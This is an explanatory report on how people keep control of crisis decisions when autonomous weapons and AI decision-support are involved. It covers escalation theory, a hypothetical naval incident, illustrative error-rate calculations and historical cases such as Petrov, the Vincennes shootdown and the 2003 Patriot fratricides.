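# Human roles in crisis management with autonomous and AI-enabled military systems

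## Crises, escalation and the people who decide

Crisis management is the effort of governments to defend their interests in a confrontation without letting it turn into a war. For most of history, people made nearly every decision in a crisis, from the head of government who chose whether to retaliate to the sailor who chose whether to fire. Armed forces now have weapons that pick and attack targets on their own, and software that shapes commanders' decisions by recommending targets or actions. They therefore face practical questions about which decisions people should keep and whether people can still make them well at machine speed. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on 2 December that the US military was working to firm up a command that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months before. According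 to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, critics at a September hearing in Washington warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can check it.

### What a crisis is, and what managing one involves

Under the standard definition in political science, a state is in a crisis when its highest decision-makers perceive a threat to basic values, a limited time in which to respond, and a high probability of military hostilities (Brecher and Wilkenfeld, *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918-2004*, 2007). This definition depends on perception, so a government is in a crisis if it imagines such a danger, but not if it fails to notice a real one.

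Johnston (2016), in *The Evolution of Interstate Security Crisis-Management Theory and Practice in China*, found that China's National Defense University simply adopted this definition in the 2015 edition of its *Science of Strategy*. Other Chinese studies add uncertainty to it, which seems right, since much of the danger comes from misjudging the other side. A crisis, then, is a confrontation between states in which war is possible, time is short and neither side is sure what the other intends.

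In *Back to the Brink*, Sweijs, Usanov and Rutten (2016) count more than 450 crises since the end of the First World War, 45% of which involved no violence. They also see some use in crises, as a substitute for war that lets states settle disputes with little loss. On this view, the crisis manager's job is to protect core interests while avoiding war, and these aims often conflict.

Cimbala (2022), in *Nuclear-Crisis Management and Cyber War*, sets out four requirements for crisis management, one of which is to reduce time pressure. In July 1914, time pressure itself became a reason for war. The great powers had war plans built on rigid mobilisation timetables, and leaders in Berlin, Saint Petersburg and Vienna came to believe that only prompt mobilisation and attack could save them from decisive losses.

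Managers also have to learn what the adversary intends and what it can do. Warning networks become calibrated to the routine behaviour of foreign forces, which changes in a crisis. The networks are then more likely to miss a real attack or to detect one that is not there.

Signalling means using actions or messages to show an adversary one's resolve, restraint or intentions. Sacks (2023), in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, points out that a signal works only if the other side receives it and reads it as intended. Because words alone are easy to offer, states often signal in ways that involve risk or sacrifice. The political scientist James Fearon described two ways of doing so. A leader can "tie hands" by staking political credibility on a response, or "sink costs" by committing resources in advance, for instance by deploying troops abroad. The United States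 sent an Army brigade to West Berlin in 1961 so that Soviet forces could not invade without fighting American soldiers. Restraint is harder to convey. Forces on alert are supposed to show both that they will fight if attacked and that they will not attack first, and Cimbala thinks this mixed message is hard to send even under the best conditions.

Finally, each side should leave the other a way out. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy publicly promised that the United States would not attack Cuba and privately agreed to remove American Jupiter missiles from NATO allies. This let the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, withdraw his missiles from Cuba without humiliation. Kennedy and his advisers reached this idea only after some days of deliberation, once they better understood how events looked from Moscow.

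In principle, the major powers agree about most of this. By 2007 an American and a Chinese research institute had accepted a common list of principles, which Johnston reproduces: communicating clearly and constantly, keeping goals limited, showing restraint even under provocation, and issuing no ultimatums. The two countries may not follow these principles in practice. Two Chinese specialists argue that the standard principles no longer apply once a country's "core interests" are under threat. *Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 monograph from RAND, an American research institute, found that American and Chinese military doctrine favoured surprise, speed and deep strikes, which is close to the opposite of what crisis managers recommend.

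### How crises escalate

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a confrontation that at least one side regards as significant. In the 1960s, the strategist Herman Kahn pictured it as a ladder with 44 rungs, running from minor friction to all-out nuclear war. RAND's analysts find this picture misleading because "you cannot fall up a ladder". They instead compare escalation to going down a treacherous mountainside, which a climber may do on purpose or by slipping. They distinguish three ways that escalation can happen.

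*Deliberate escalation* occurs when a state chooses an action knowing that the other side will probably see it as a step up. Germany began unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War to strangle the British economy, accepting the risk that angry neutral states would join its enemies. States sometimes also escalate to send a signal. American planners hoped that gradually intensifying the bombing of North Vietnam between 1965 and 1967 would show Hanoi what was coming next, but the signal was less clear to Hanoi than they intended.

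*Inadvertent escalation* occurs when one side acts deliberately but does not expect the other to see the act as escalatory. In late 1950, United Nations forces under American leadership drove deep into North Korea. Washington had considered and dismissed the possibility that China would intervene. Beijing had tried to warn Washington, but too subtly, and did not realise that the warning had failed. China entered the war, which went on for two more years. Later work in Chinese records suggests that the crossing of the 38th parallel provoked Beijing, rather than the advance towards the Yalu River on China's border, far to the north, as historians had long assumed. The officers who crossed the parallel had little chance of recognising a threshold that scholars took decades to identify.

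*Accidental escalation* comes from an event nobody intended, such as a malfunction or a mistaken engagement. On 24 August 1940 a small force of German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force bombed Berlin the following night, and that raid contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Threats may deter a state that is weighing a deliberate step, but they don't help with a state that does not know it is about to cross a line. That state has to be told where the line is. Preventing accidents requires reliable equipment, training and clear rules of engagement, the orders that tell forces when they may fire. The remedies can also conflict. *Dangerous Thresholds* describes measures that deter an enemy's deliberate attack but make escalatory accidents more likely. Real events also mix the categories, as when the accidental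 bombing of London was followed by a deliberate raid on Berlin.

The literature uses the terms for different kinds of escalation loosely. The narrow sense of "inadvertent" goes back to Posen's *Inadvertent Escalation* (1992), which describes pressure for nuclear escalation that grows out of ordinary conventional operations, without an accident or any preference for nuclear war. Johnson's *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (2021) keeps that sense but groups it under "unintentional" escalation, along with accidental escalation and "catalytic" escalation, which a third party sets off. CNAS (2022), a Washington think tank, divides escalation into deliberate, unintentional and accidental. An analysis published by Russia Matters applies "inadvertent escalation" to the Lebanon war of 2006 and the Gaza operation of 2014, where it says tactical accidents grew into major fighting.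 From here on, this report uses "inadvertent" in the narrow sense, for escalation that starts with an intentional act, and "accidental" for escalation that starts with an event nobody intended.

### Weapons, advisers and the loop

An *autonomous weapon system* is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without a human operator carrying out those tasks. In *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law*, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, explains that the weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that fits a general "target profile". The user therefore does not choose the specific target, and may not know what it is or exactly when and where the strike will occur.

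An *AI decision-support system* is software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions to a person, who formally decides. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* treats it as a separate source of risk, because the software can be unreliable and people may rely on it too much.

In a *remotely operated system*, a person stays in control from a distance. The pilot of a remotely flown drone may be a continent away, but still watches the picture, chooses the target and releases the weapon. News reports often confuse remote operation with autonomy. A single aircraft can combine a remote pilot, software that suggests targets and a missile that steers itself.

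People usually describe the human role in an attack by its place in a "loop" of decision and action. A human *in the loop* must approve each engagement. A human *on the loop* can supervise the weapon and stop it. A human *out of the loop* has no part in the engagement after the weapon is activated. Autonomous weapon systems can have humans on the loop or out of the loop.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) shows how the US military applies these terms. The categories depend on what the operator does and very little on how sophisticated the technology is. A "fire and forget" missile counts as in the loop because a person picked the target, even though the missile uses autonomous functions to deliver its effect after launch. People still decide to switch on an out-of-the-loop weapon in a certain place for a certain purpose.

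None of this vocabulary has official standing between states. International forums have not agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, sees the same disagreement as a gap in the Pentagon's own push to put AI into weapons. Autonomous weapons are also distinct from the large language models that dominate the news about AI. During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over access to the company's Claude models, the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* noted that no such frontier model was publicly known to be in use inside an American autonomous weapon.

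### Who decides what, and how fast

Crisis management with these systems involves many more people than one person and one machine. The table lists them from the top of the hierarchy to the bottom, followed by those who did their work long before the crisis. The times are rough orders of magnitude and vary a lot from case to case.

| Role | What they can decide in a crisis | Time they have |
| --- | --- | --- |
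| Political leader | Whether to retaliate, negotiate or wait; what to tell the adversary; what limits to put on the forces | Hours to days, but minutes if sensors report incoming missiles |
| Theatre commander, who leads all forces in a region | Where forces go, how high their alert is, which autonomous systems may operate and where | Hours, sometimes days |
| Planner and legal adviser | Which options and targets to put before the commander; whether to advise that a strike is lawful | Days for a plan, hours or minutes for a new target |
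| Commander on the spot, such as a ship's captain | Whether to treat an approaching aircraft or drone as hostile; whether to warn, fire or pull back | Minutes |
| Operator or supervisor | Whether to approve, stop or override an engagement | Seconds to minutes |
| Designers and testers | Nothing by then; earlier, what the machine treats as a target and what it does when it loses contact | Months to years beforehand |

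Political leaders have the most authority and usually the most time, but they tend to lack detailed information. *Crisis management in the nuclear age*, a technical report on the superpowers, lists what they must do in a short period: gather information, weigh options, talk to adversaries and allies, and carry out decisions through large, widely dispersed organisations. Those organisations run largely on standing orders, a great many of which take effect as a crisis begins and deepens, and leaders rarely know them all. Cimbala gives the example of a head of government who authorises a higher alert without realising that it brings more permissive rules of engagement. Something like this happened in 1962, when parts of the US military followed standard procedures that were unfamiliar to the national leadership and could have led to escalation. RAND counts such cases as accidental escalation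 too, because leaders did not intend what their forces deliberately did.

Lower in the chain of command, a ship's captain can see an approaching drone but may know little of what diplomats said that morning. RAND's analysts think accidental escalation usually starts at this level, on the front line. CNAS wants officers to consider "escalation risk" as routinely as risk to their forces. By this it means the chance that an enemy will respond to their actions with greater force or a wider confrontation, and how bad that would be.

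The designers and testers of an autonomous weapon make some of the judgements that a captain would otherwise make in a crisis. US policy requires tests to show that such a weapon completes its engagements within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions, and that, if it cannot, it breaks off or asks the operator for more input. Senior officials must approve most such systems before formal development and again before fielding. All of these people make their decisions without knowing in which crisis the weapon will be used. An engineer can specify a patrol area, but can hardly predict how a rival government will interpret an attack there years later.

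RAND's analysts wrote in 2008 that it is almost an axiom that "weapons do not escalate; rather, people escalate with weapons". Autonomous weapons make the axiom somewhat harder to maintain, and many experts want to preserve it by keeping human judgement in important decisions. The Cuban missile crisis is the most popular evidence that human judgement lowers the risk of escalation, but the crises of July 1914 and Korea in 1950 escalated with people in every post. The MIT Center for International Studies' *Wars Are Not Accidents* argues that few wars have broken out without policymakers' authorisation (it calls such wars "inadvertent", another sense of the word). This suggests that a stray drone is unlikely to start a war by itself, but also that people have usually approved the wars that did start.

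If human judgement does help, the next question is what people must control for it to make a difference. An operator who has four seconds to decide whether to press an approval button is in the loop but may contribute almost nothing to the decision. "Meaningful human control" is the demand that people have enough knowledge, time and power over a weapon's use to determine its effects and answer for them.

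Governments went through nearly all of those 450-odd crises without autonomous weapons, so the historical record offers little evidence of how such weapons would change one. Researchers instead simulate crises by having officers and officials play opposing sides, asking experts to talk through a written scenario or, more recently, letting language models make the decisions. It is unclear whether these exercises can show how people and machines would behave in a real crisis.

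## How autonomous weapons can escalate a crisis

Experts who fear that an autonomous weapon could turn a crisis into a war reason mostly from hypothetical cases. Leys's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, for example, presents five scenarios in which such weapons might change a confrontation between the United States and an adversary. A single hypothetical incident is enough to illustrate the main arguments.

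Suppose two countries, Astria and Belmar, both claim a shoal. Astria patrols it with uncrewed boats that carry small missiles, and their software is allowed to fire without human approval if the sensors detect an attack. Belmar keeps a crewed frigate and some uncrewed boats nearby. Relations have been bad for weeks. One of Astria's boats fires on the frigate and kills four sailors. Nobody in Astria's government ordered this, and the defence minister hears of it twenty minutes later.

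The escalation is accidental if the software misread its sensor data. It is inadvertent if Astria meant its boats to fire on any ship that came so close, but misjudged how Belmar would react.

### No time to consult

Astria's navy would have had a sensible reason to let the boat fire without permission. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) explains that a remotely controlled weapon has to wait for its operator's command, which gives an autonomous opponent a clear tactical advantage. A weapon that needs no radio link also can't be disabled by jamming one. Altmann and Sauer expect people to keep general oversight and any decision that can wait a few minutes without losing the fight. Few decisions can wait that long when hostile swarms are close together.

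Armed forces already accept this logic in one narrow area, air and missile defence. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told 80,000 Hours that countries have had automated defences of this kind since at least the 1980s, because incoming missiles can arrive too fast for people to respond. In 2016 Bob Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, said the United States would delegate lethal authority only for things that outpace human reactions, but conceded that a rival more willing to delegate might force it to reconsider.

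Autonomous weapons can escalate a crisis by removing the time people have to check whether an attack is real. During the Cold War, both superpowers received false warnings of nuclear attack. Some came from sunlight reflecting off clouds, and one came from training tapes that someone had accidentally fed into the warning system. Altmann and Sauer note that officers had time to double-check because bombers took hours to arrive and missiles took 10 to 30 minutes.

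An Astrian lieutenant with three minutes to spare could radio the frigate, call headquarters or turn away. Turning away gives up little, allows the two governments the rest of the day to talk, and doesn't commit the lieutenant to doing the same the next day. Engineers could program the autonomous boat to turn away too, but somebody would have to decide months earlier that giving ground at this shoal is acceptable. Once Belmar worked out the rule, it could clear the area by driving at the boats.

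Fast fighting at sea also puts pressure on national leaders. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) describes how a government that fears losing a conventional war very quickly might adopt riskier nuclear postures, such as launching on warning or giving local commanders advance authority to fire. Hurried people also fall back on quick, intuitive judgement. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) adds that AI can overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis, so even a leader who has an hour to decide may not use it well.

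### Firing by mistake

The software on an autonomous boat can misread a scene that a sailor would read correctly. Altmann and Sauer give the example of software mistaking sun glint for a rocket flame. A third party could also cause such an error on purpose by hacking the boat or feeding its sensors false signals.

Better training data would help, but little suitable data exists. Horowitz points out that developers would have to train a missile-warning algorithm on simulated attacks, since there is no large record of real ones. They would have the same problem with naval confrontations over shoals, since few have led to war. Lindsay (2023) argues more generally in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* that commercial AI does well with plentiful data and constant practice, while wars are rare and confusing. If he is right, an error rate measured in peacetime trials is a poor guide to the error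 rate in a crisis.

The standard example of a person catching such a mistake is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet watch officer whose screen showed five incoming American missiles one night in September 1983. He reported a malfunction, and he was right. According to Scharre, Petrov's reasons mostly came from outside the system. He knew that the warning satellites were new and that new technology often fails, and he couldn't see why the Americans would attack with only five missiles. He also called the ground radar stations, which had detected nothing. An officer at the shoal could likewise use evidence from outside the system, such as sailors smoking on the frigate's deck. But Petrov later said he had thought the odds of a real attack were about even, so his story is weak evidence that people catch such errors reliably.

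A recent close call involved a decision-support system rather than an autonomous weapon. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, described an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The report circulated in the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran, after a chatbot misidentified the cargo. By the time the mistake came to light, armed personnel were preparing to board and military aircraft were in the air, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*. One source said that the report "almost started a war".

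People stopped that operation, but people had also passed the false report along. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) stresses that the model misled the military while people were directly supervising it. If the error had been in a weapon's targeting software, there would have been no planning stage in which to find it.

### How small error rates add up

A low error rate may not be reassuring over many encounters. Suppose that an Astrian boat has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a wrong engagement each time it meets a foreign vessel, and that the outcome of one encounter does not affect the next. The chance of getting through 500 encounters without an error is 0.999^500, or about 0.61, which leaves a 39% chance of at least one wrong engagement.

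If a person reviews each engagement before the boat fires and catches 80% of errors, the rate per encounter falls to 1 in 5,000. If the reviewer catches only 20%, it falls to 1 in 1,250.

| Reviewer | Chance of a wrong engagement per encounter | Chance of at least one in 500 encounters | Chance of at least one in 2,500 encounters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.1% | 39% | 92% |
| Catches 20% of errors | 0.08% | 33% | 86% |
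| Catches 80% of errors | 0.02% | 10% | 39% |

These numbers are illustrative and describe no real weapon. They show that a human reviewer can help a lot or only a little, depending on how many errors the reviewer catches. Sending out enough additional boats can also cancel the benefit of a good reviewer. If Astria hires reviewers who catch 80% of errors and then sends out five times as many boats, it is back at 39%.

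The independence assumption ignores causes of error that the boats share. All of Astria's boats run the same software, so they share any flaw in it, and the same low sun shines on every boat at the shoal. In the extreme case where all 500 encounters go right or wrong together, the chance of any error is only 0.1%, but an error means 500 wrong engagements. The average is half a wrong engagement per 500 encounters, whether or not the errors are independent. Assuming independence therefore tends to overstate the chance of at least one mistake and understate the chance of many at once. A cluster of mistakes is probably worse for crisis management, because Belmar might dismiss one shot as a fault but would interpret six shots along a front as an offensive.

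The error rate is also unlikely to stay constant in a crisis, when ships behave unusually and adversaries try to deceive each other's sensors. The reviewer's errors are not independent of the machine's either. Both rely on the same sensor data, so the cases the software gets wrong are likely to be hard for the reviewer too, and automation bias makes the reviewer more likely to accept the software's mistakes.

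### Machines reacting to machines

After the first shot, Belmar's uncrewed boats return fire automatically. The other Astrian boats detect the fire and spread out to attack from several sides, which is sound tactics. Belmar's software classifies the manoeuvre as the start of a swarm attack and fires on the nearest boats before they can get into position. All this could take a minute or two, with every program working as its owner intended after the first shot.

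Scharre calls large-scale escalation by autonomous weapons a "flash war", after the stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. That afternoon, trading algorithms reacted to one another faster than people could follow, and share prices collapsed. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law puts the losses at roughly $1 trillion. Automatic "circuit breakers" then suspended high-speed trading, and regulators later added breakers for individual stocks. A 2018 article in Foreign Policy warned that a flash war would be "downright disastrous".

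Altmann and Sauer describe how, in 2011, the pricing algorithms of two booksellers on Amazon reacted to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook cost $23.7 million. One of the sellers eventually noticed and intervened. No one had paid that price, so no harm was done.

Armed forces are in a worse position than booksellers. They cannot test in advance how their systems will interact, because neither navy will share its software with the other. And while a stock exchange has the authority to halt all its traders, no one has the authority to make both navies pause at the shoal.

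The comparison has limits, because a trade takes effect at once, while boats have to cover distance and run out of missiles. A local exchange would probably end on its own, leaving both governments to decide what to do next. Scharre thinks machine-speed fighting along an entire front is several decades away, and Altmann and Sauer see the danger only between adversaries who both have such weapons. For now, a flash skirmish seems much more likely than a flash war, but it could still kill sailors, sink boats and leave leaders with very little idea of how it started.

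A captain on either side could have broken the chain by deciding after one exchange that the situation was getting absurd and pulling back. Scharre gives the example of an order that commanders routinely give people: "You're allowed to use force to defend yourself, but don't start a war." Officers can act on that order even though nobody can define it exactly. Scharre doubts that AI systems would understand the consequences in the same way, though he allows that they might. Language models handle vague instructions better than older software did, which weakens his point somewhat, but navies cannot yet test how a model would apply such an order.

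### An order or a malfunction?

Belmar's government now has to work out what the attack meant. Astria's leaders may have ordered it, or they may have approved months ago the rule that led to it and since forgotten. The software may have failed. A third country may also have hacked the boat, which would be what Johnson calls catalytic escalation.

The wreckage of a boat won't show whether it was autonomous or remotely controlled, because the two can look identical from the outside. Altmann and Sauer write that the difference may be little more than a checkbox in the software. Horowitz likewise notes that outsiders cannot directly observe how autonomous a system is, and that it is hard to show that a software failure was an accident.

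If Astria says the attack was a malfunction, Belmar has little reason to believe that statement alone, because a government that had ordered the attack could say the same. Astria could support its claim by handing over the boat's data and code, but these would show Belmar how the boats choose targets, which Astria would be very reluctant to reveal during a confrontation.

Autonomous systems can also miss signals that people send them. Before the shot, the frigate's captain might have switched on all the lights and trained the guns away from the boat, which any naval officer would recognise as an attempt to look harmless. Software responds to such gestures only if its designers thought to include them.

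If a crew had been aboard, Astria would have had more ways to make its account believable. The officer in charge could have radioed the frigate at once, stopped firing and picked up survivors. Afterwards, investigators could question the officer, and the government could put the officer on trial, which would be hard to fake. Belmar might still doubt a claim of human error, since governments do blame subordinates for orders they gave themselves, but it could judge the officer's conduct as well as Astria's press release.

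### When no crew is at risk

Astria might never have sent a crewed boat so close to a hostile frigate at night during a tense week. Somebody would have asked what would happen if the crew died. Nobody has to ask that about an uncrewed boat, so the patrol goes ahead.

Altmann and Sauer argue that keeping soldiers out of harm's way has a political effect as much as a military one. It is good in itself, but it lowers the political risk of using force, particularly in democracies. Small autonomous weapons may also be cheap enough to throw away, and swarms of them are hard to defend against. None of these three features is new on its own, but Altmann and Sauer argue that together they give a state a strong incentive to attack first.

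Some evidence goes against the political part of the argument. *Do Robots Lure Us to War?*, a 2023 RAND dissertation, tested whether robotic technology would raise Russian public support for a military intervention in a hypothetical scenario. The technology had no significant effect, and moral arguments moved opinion the most. The study covered only one country and one scenario, and the Kremlin may not care much what the public thinks. Still, the result weakens the assumption that voters hold leaders back mainly out of fear of casualties.

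Human control does little about this problem. If an operator in a bunker had steered the boat and approved each shot, Astria's leaders would still have had no crew to worry about. Much of the concern comes from experience with remotely piloted drones, which people control. Leaders hesitate to send a crew because the crew would be in danger. To restore that hesitation, a country has to put sailors on the boat or require officials to approve or reject risky uncrewed patrols as if sailors were aboard.

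### The sceptics' case

*Algorithmic Stability*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, objects that claims about AI and escalation rest on literature reviews, imagined scenarios and illustrative wargames. The objection applies to the incident at the shoal, but it applies equally to reassuring claims about AI. Horowitz says nobody yet has the evidence to settle the matter.

Horowitz argues that nuclear powers are deterred from attacking each other when both have a secure "second-strike capability", meaning their nuclear forces could survive a surprise attack and still retaliate. Neither side then gains much by striking first, even in a bad crisis, and neither has much reason to risk using unreliable AI to speed up its response. He expects dangerous uses of AI mainly from states that doubt their forces would survive. He names North Korea and perhaps Pakistan as possible cases, and thinks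 Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear delivery systems fits the pattern.

AI would undermine this balance if it let one side find the other's missile submarines and mobile launchers, as some analysts fear. Horowitz doubts that this will happen soon. An attacker would have to track every launcher at once and hit them all before they moved, and monitoring the oceans would take advances in batteries and other hardware as well as AI. If he is right, a shooting at the shoal is unlikely to end in nuclear war, because neither government would feel it had to launch first. It could still end in a conventional war, which the theory covers much less. Horowitz also accepts that faster conventional fighting could put pressure on nuclear decisions.

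Experience may reduce misuse too. In Horowitz's model, people first trust a new technology too much, then too little, and eventually about as much as it deserves. Too little trust can also do harm. Union generals in the American Civil War stuck with muzzle-loading rifles when better ones were available. The most dangerous period is when armed forces are enthusiastic enough to deploy a system that is still unreliable. In partial support of the model, Horowitz and Lauren Kahn found that people with a little knowledge of AI were the most prone to overconfidence. AI might even help in a crisis. Detecting a launch faster would give leaders more minutes to think, and tired or angry people also make deadly mistakes.

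This is a plausible account of how armies learn, but they may deploy AI widely before they have learned when to trust it. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 aims to give three million personnel access to leading models, and the incident with the Chinese ship a few months later looks a lot like the overconfident stage. Crises are also rare, so operators would gain most of their experience in peacetime, when the software faces easier conditions.

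Another argument is that losing a machine provokes less anger than losing a crew. If Belmar had sunk an empty Astrian boat, Astria could have protested, sent another and taken no further action. Players in Erik Lin-Greenberg's wargames reacted similarly to the loss of drones. The argument is strong when only machines are lost. But at the shoal a machine killed people, and the fact that no Astrian had pulled the trigger would hardly calm Belmar's public.

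AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* complains that government agencies, foundations and Anthropic have paid for scores of studies of AI and nuclear war. This funding may explain why the subject gets so much attention, but it doesn't show that the studies are wrong. The essay's title is also closer than it sounds to the view of Slovic and Lin, who are worried about AI but don't expect it to start a war by itself either. They fear that it will amplify the blind spots of the people who could start one.

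Requiring a person to approve every shot may invite attack by slowing forces down, and this is the hardest objection for supporters of the rule to answer. If Astria's boats must wait for permission, Belmar can jam the radio link and sink them while they wait. Knowing this, Belmar may be more tempted to strike, so a rule meant to prevent escalation could cause it. Robert Work asked, in a question Scharre likes to quote, what the United States should do if rivals hand decisions to machines that decide badly but faster. However, players in a 2020 RAND wargame found that machine speed could itself cause escalation nobody wanted.

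A partial answer is to let systems act at machine speed only where this protects a ship without killing anyone. Shooting down an incoming missile takes seconds and destroys an object, while an attack on a crewed frigate can usually wait for a person to decide. But defence can become attack, because some existing defensive systems can automatically target the source of incoming fire, which at the shoal may be a ship with two hundred people on board.

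## How well people judge what machines tell them

The reviewers who checked Astria's boats were hypothetical. The evidence on how well real people catch a machine's errors comes from a few incidents in which people had minutes to decide whether to believe a display, and a few recent experiments.

### Petrov and the five missiles

Stanislav Petrov was in command at a secret Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow on the night of 26 September 1983. In an interview for the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, he remembered a siren and a red screen with the word "launch" on it. The computer rated the reliability of the alert as "highest". Four more launch alerts followed, and the wording changed to "missile strike".

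Petrov knew the system unusually well because he was a software engineer who spent most of his time tuning its programs, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018). The Soviet Union had put the system into service in late 1982, before it was fully ready. The alert bothered him because it showed few missiles and the ground radars had detected nothing. Its strength bothered him too, since a target had to pass 28 or 29 checks before the computer confirmed it, and he doubted that a real one could have passed them all under those conditions.

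According to Russia Matters, Petrov had ten minutes to decide whether the missile warning was real. Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, which draws on a Washington Post interview, says he decided in under five, largely on a guess. He phoned the duty officer at army headquarters and reported a malfunction. He knew he was right only after 23 minutes had passed without an explosion. Sunlight on clouds had caused the false alarm, a kind of error the system's designers had tried to prevent. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* explains that Soviet satellites watched the edge of the Earth because a rising missile would stand out against black space and natural light was less likely to look like a launch there.

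Petrov thought that any of his colleagues would have raised the alarm. They were professional soldiers who had learned to give and obey orders, and he was the only officer on the team with a civilian education. Nobody can check this, but if he was right, the outcome depended on who happened to be on shift, and the incident is weaker evidence for human judgement than people usually take it to be.

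Petrov's decision may also have mattered less than people think, including the BBC, which describes a retaliatory strike as almost certain had he confirmed the attack. The computer had already sent the alert to the General Staff automatically, at least three higher command centres would have assessed it, and Soviet forces planned to retaliate only after nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil. He still made the right decision under great pressure, without knowing what his superiors would do.

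### The Vincennes and the climbing airliner

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) concluded that the ship's Aegis air-defence system had worked as designed and that its data were accurate. The system's tapes show an aircraft climbing past 12,000 feet at about 380 knots and transmitting a code that civilian aircraft use, but the crew believed that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards them.

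The operator based his mistaken identification on a real signal. The airliner had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military and civilian aircraft shared. He selected the airliner on his screen, but the equipment that read identification codes did not follow it automatically. For almost 90 seconds he left that equipment pointing at the airfield, where it probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The code it received matched one that Iranian F-14s used, so he announced an F-14.

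A sailor looked for the flight in the published timetable but could not find it. In *The Fog of War*, a history written for the US Navy, Cox (2018) attributes this partly to the dark room, a difference in time zones and the flight's late departure. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, but nobody else questioned the F-14 label.

Captain William Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after first hearing of a possible threat. He was also in a gun battle with Iranian speedboats. One of his guns had jammed, and he had ordered such a sharp turn to aim the other that loose equipment flew across the room. His crew radioed ten warnings to the aircraft and got no answer, but none of the warnings went out on the air traffic control frequencies the pilot was using.

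The altitude reports that reached Rogers were correct until the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away. In the last half-minute, a crewman began reporting that it was descending. The investigators thought he might have misread his screen, or called out distances that other people heard as altitudes. Cox's explanation is that Rogers asked about the aircraft using a track number that the computer had since reassigned to an American jet, which really was descending. The investigators found no sign of one common kind of track mix-up, and no one has fully reconciled the two explanations.

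Navy medical staff who advised the investigation called the crew's error "scenario fulfillment". Once people had decided they were watching an F-14 attack, they unconsciously distorted new data to fit that belief. Several crew members later remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet. The airliner passed through that altitude only as it fell, about half a minute after the missiles hit it.

It is unclear whether accurate reports would have saved the aircraft. The investigators wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on Aegis data alone. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff disagreed. He pointed out that an attacker could transmit a civilian code and attack from 13,000 feet. Even with accurate reports, he argued, Rogers would still have had a ship to protect and an aircraft he could not identify. The Navy disciplined nobody. Cox reports that some other officers at the scene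 blamed Rogers's aggressiveness for getting him into the situation.

Commander David Carlson of the frigate USS Sides, who was following the same aircraft on a less advanced radar, might have stopped the Vincennes from firing. He aimed his missile radar at the aircraft, which usually makes a fighter pilot react, but it did not react. It was also climbing steadily and giving off none of the emissions that he would have detected from an F-14, so he concluded that it was an airliner. But he assumed that the Vincennes had better information and did not share his conclusion. According to a U.S. Naval Institute account, his specialists identified the aircraft's commercial code at almost the moment the Vincennes fired.

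The regional commander approved the engagement from his headquarters, partly because he trusted Aegis. He had no usable live data link, so he could not check the ship's reports. Both men deferred to Aegis, but its operators had reached a conclusion that contradicted the correct information it had recorded.

Petrov and the crew of the Vincennes both interpreted an ambiguous display in light of what they already believed about the enemy. Such outside knowledge helps only when it happens to fit the case. Petrov believed that a real attack would be massive, which led him to the right conclusion. Rogers and his crew had heard warnings of an unusual Iranian attack over the Fourth of July weekend and knew that Iranian F-14s had just moved to Bandar Abbas, which misled them.

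### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is an American air-defence system that can fire at aircraft and missiles with very little human input. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado near the Kuwaiti border, killing its two crew members. On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

In the first case, the software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so the battery's own radar appeared to be the target. The system for identifying friendly aircraft got no valid reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, accepted the classification and fired. In the second case, the supposed threat was a ballistic missile.

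*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes the accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures. An error in an automated aid started it, and an organisation that routinely used the automated settings let it continue. Blaming "the operator" misses this, because it suggests that a more alert person could have prevented the accidents. The British Ministry of Defence's 2004 accident summary found that the crew that shot down the Tornado had trained mostly on generic threats, and little on recognising false alarms.

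In *Meaning-Less Human Control* (2021), Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts link such accidents to decades of automation in air defence, which they argue has turned operators from active controllers into supervisors who mostly watch. Operators often lack a working understanding of how the system selects a target, enough knowledge of what is happening around them, and the time to question a result, but they remain formally responsible for the decision to fire.

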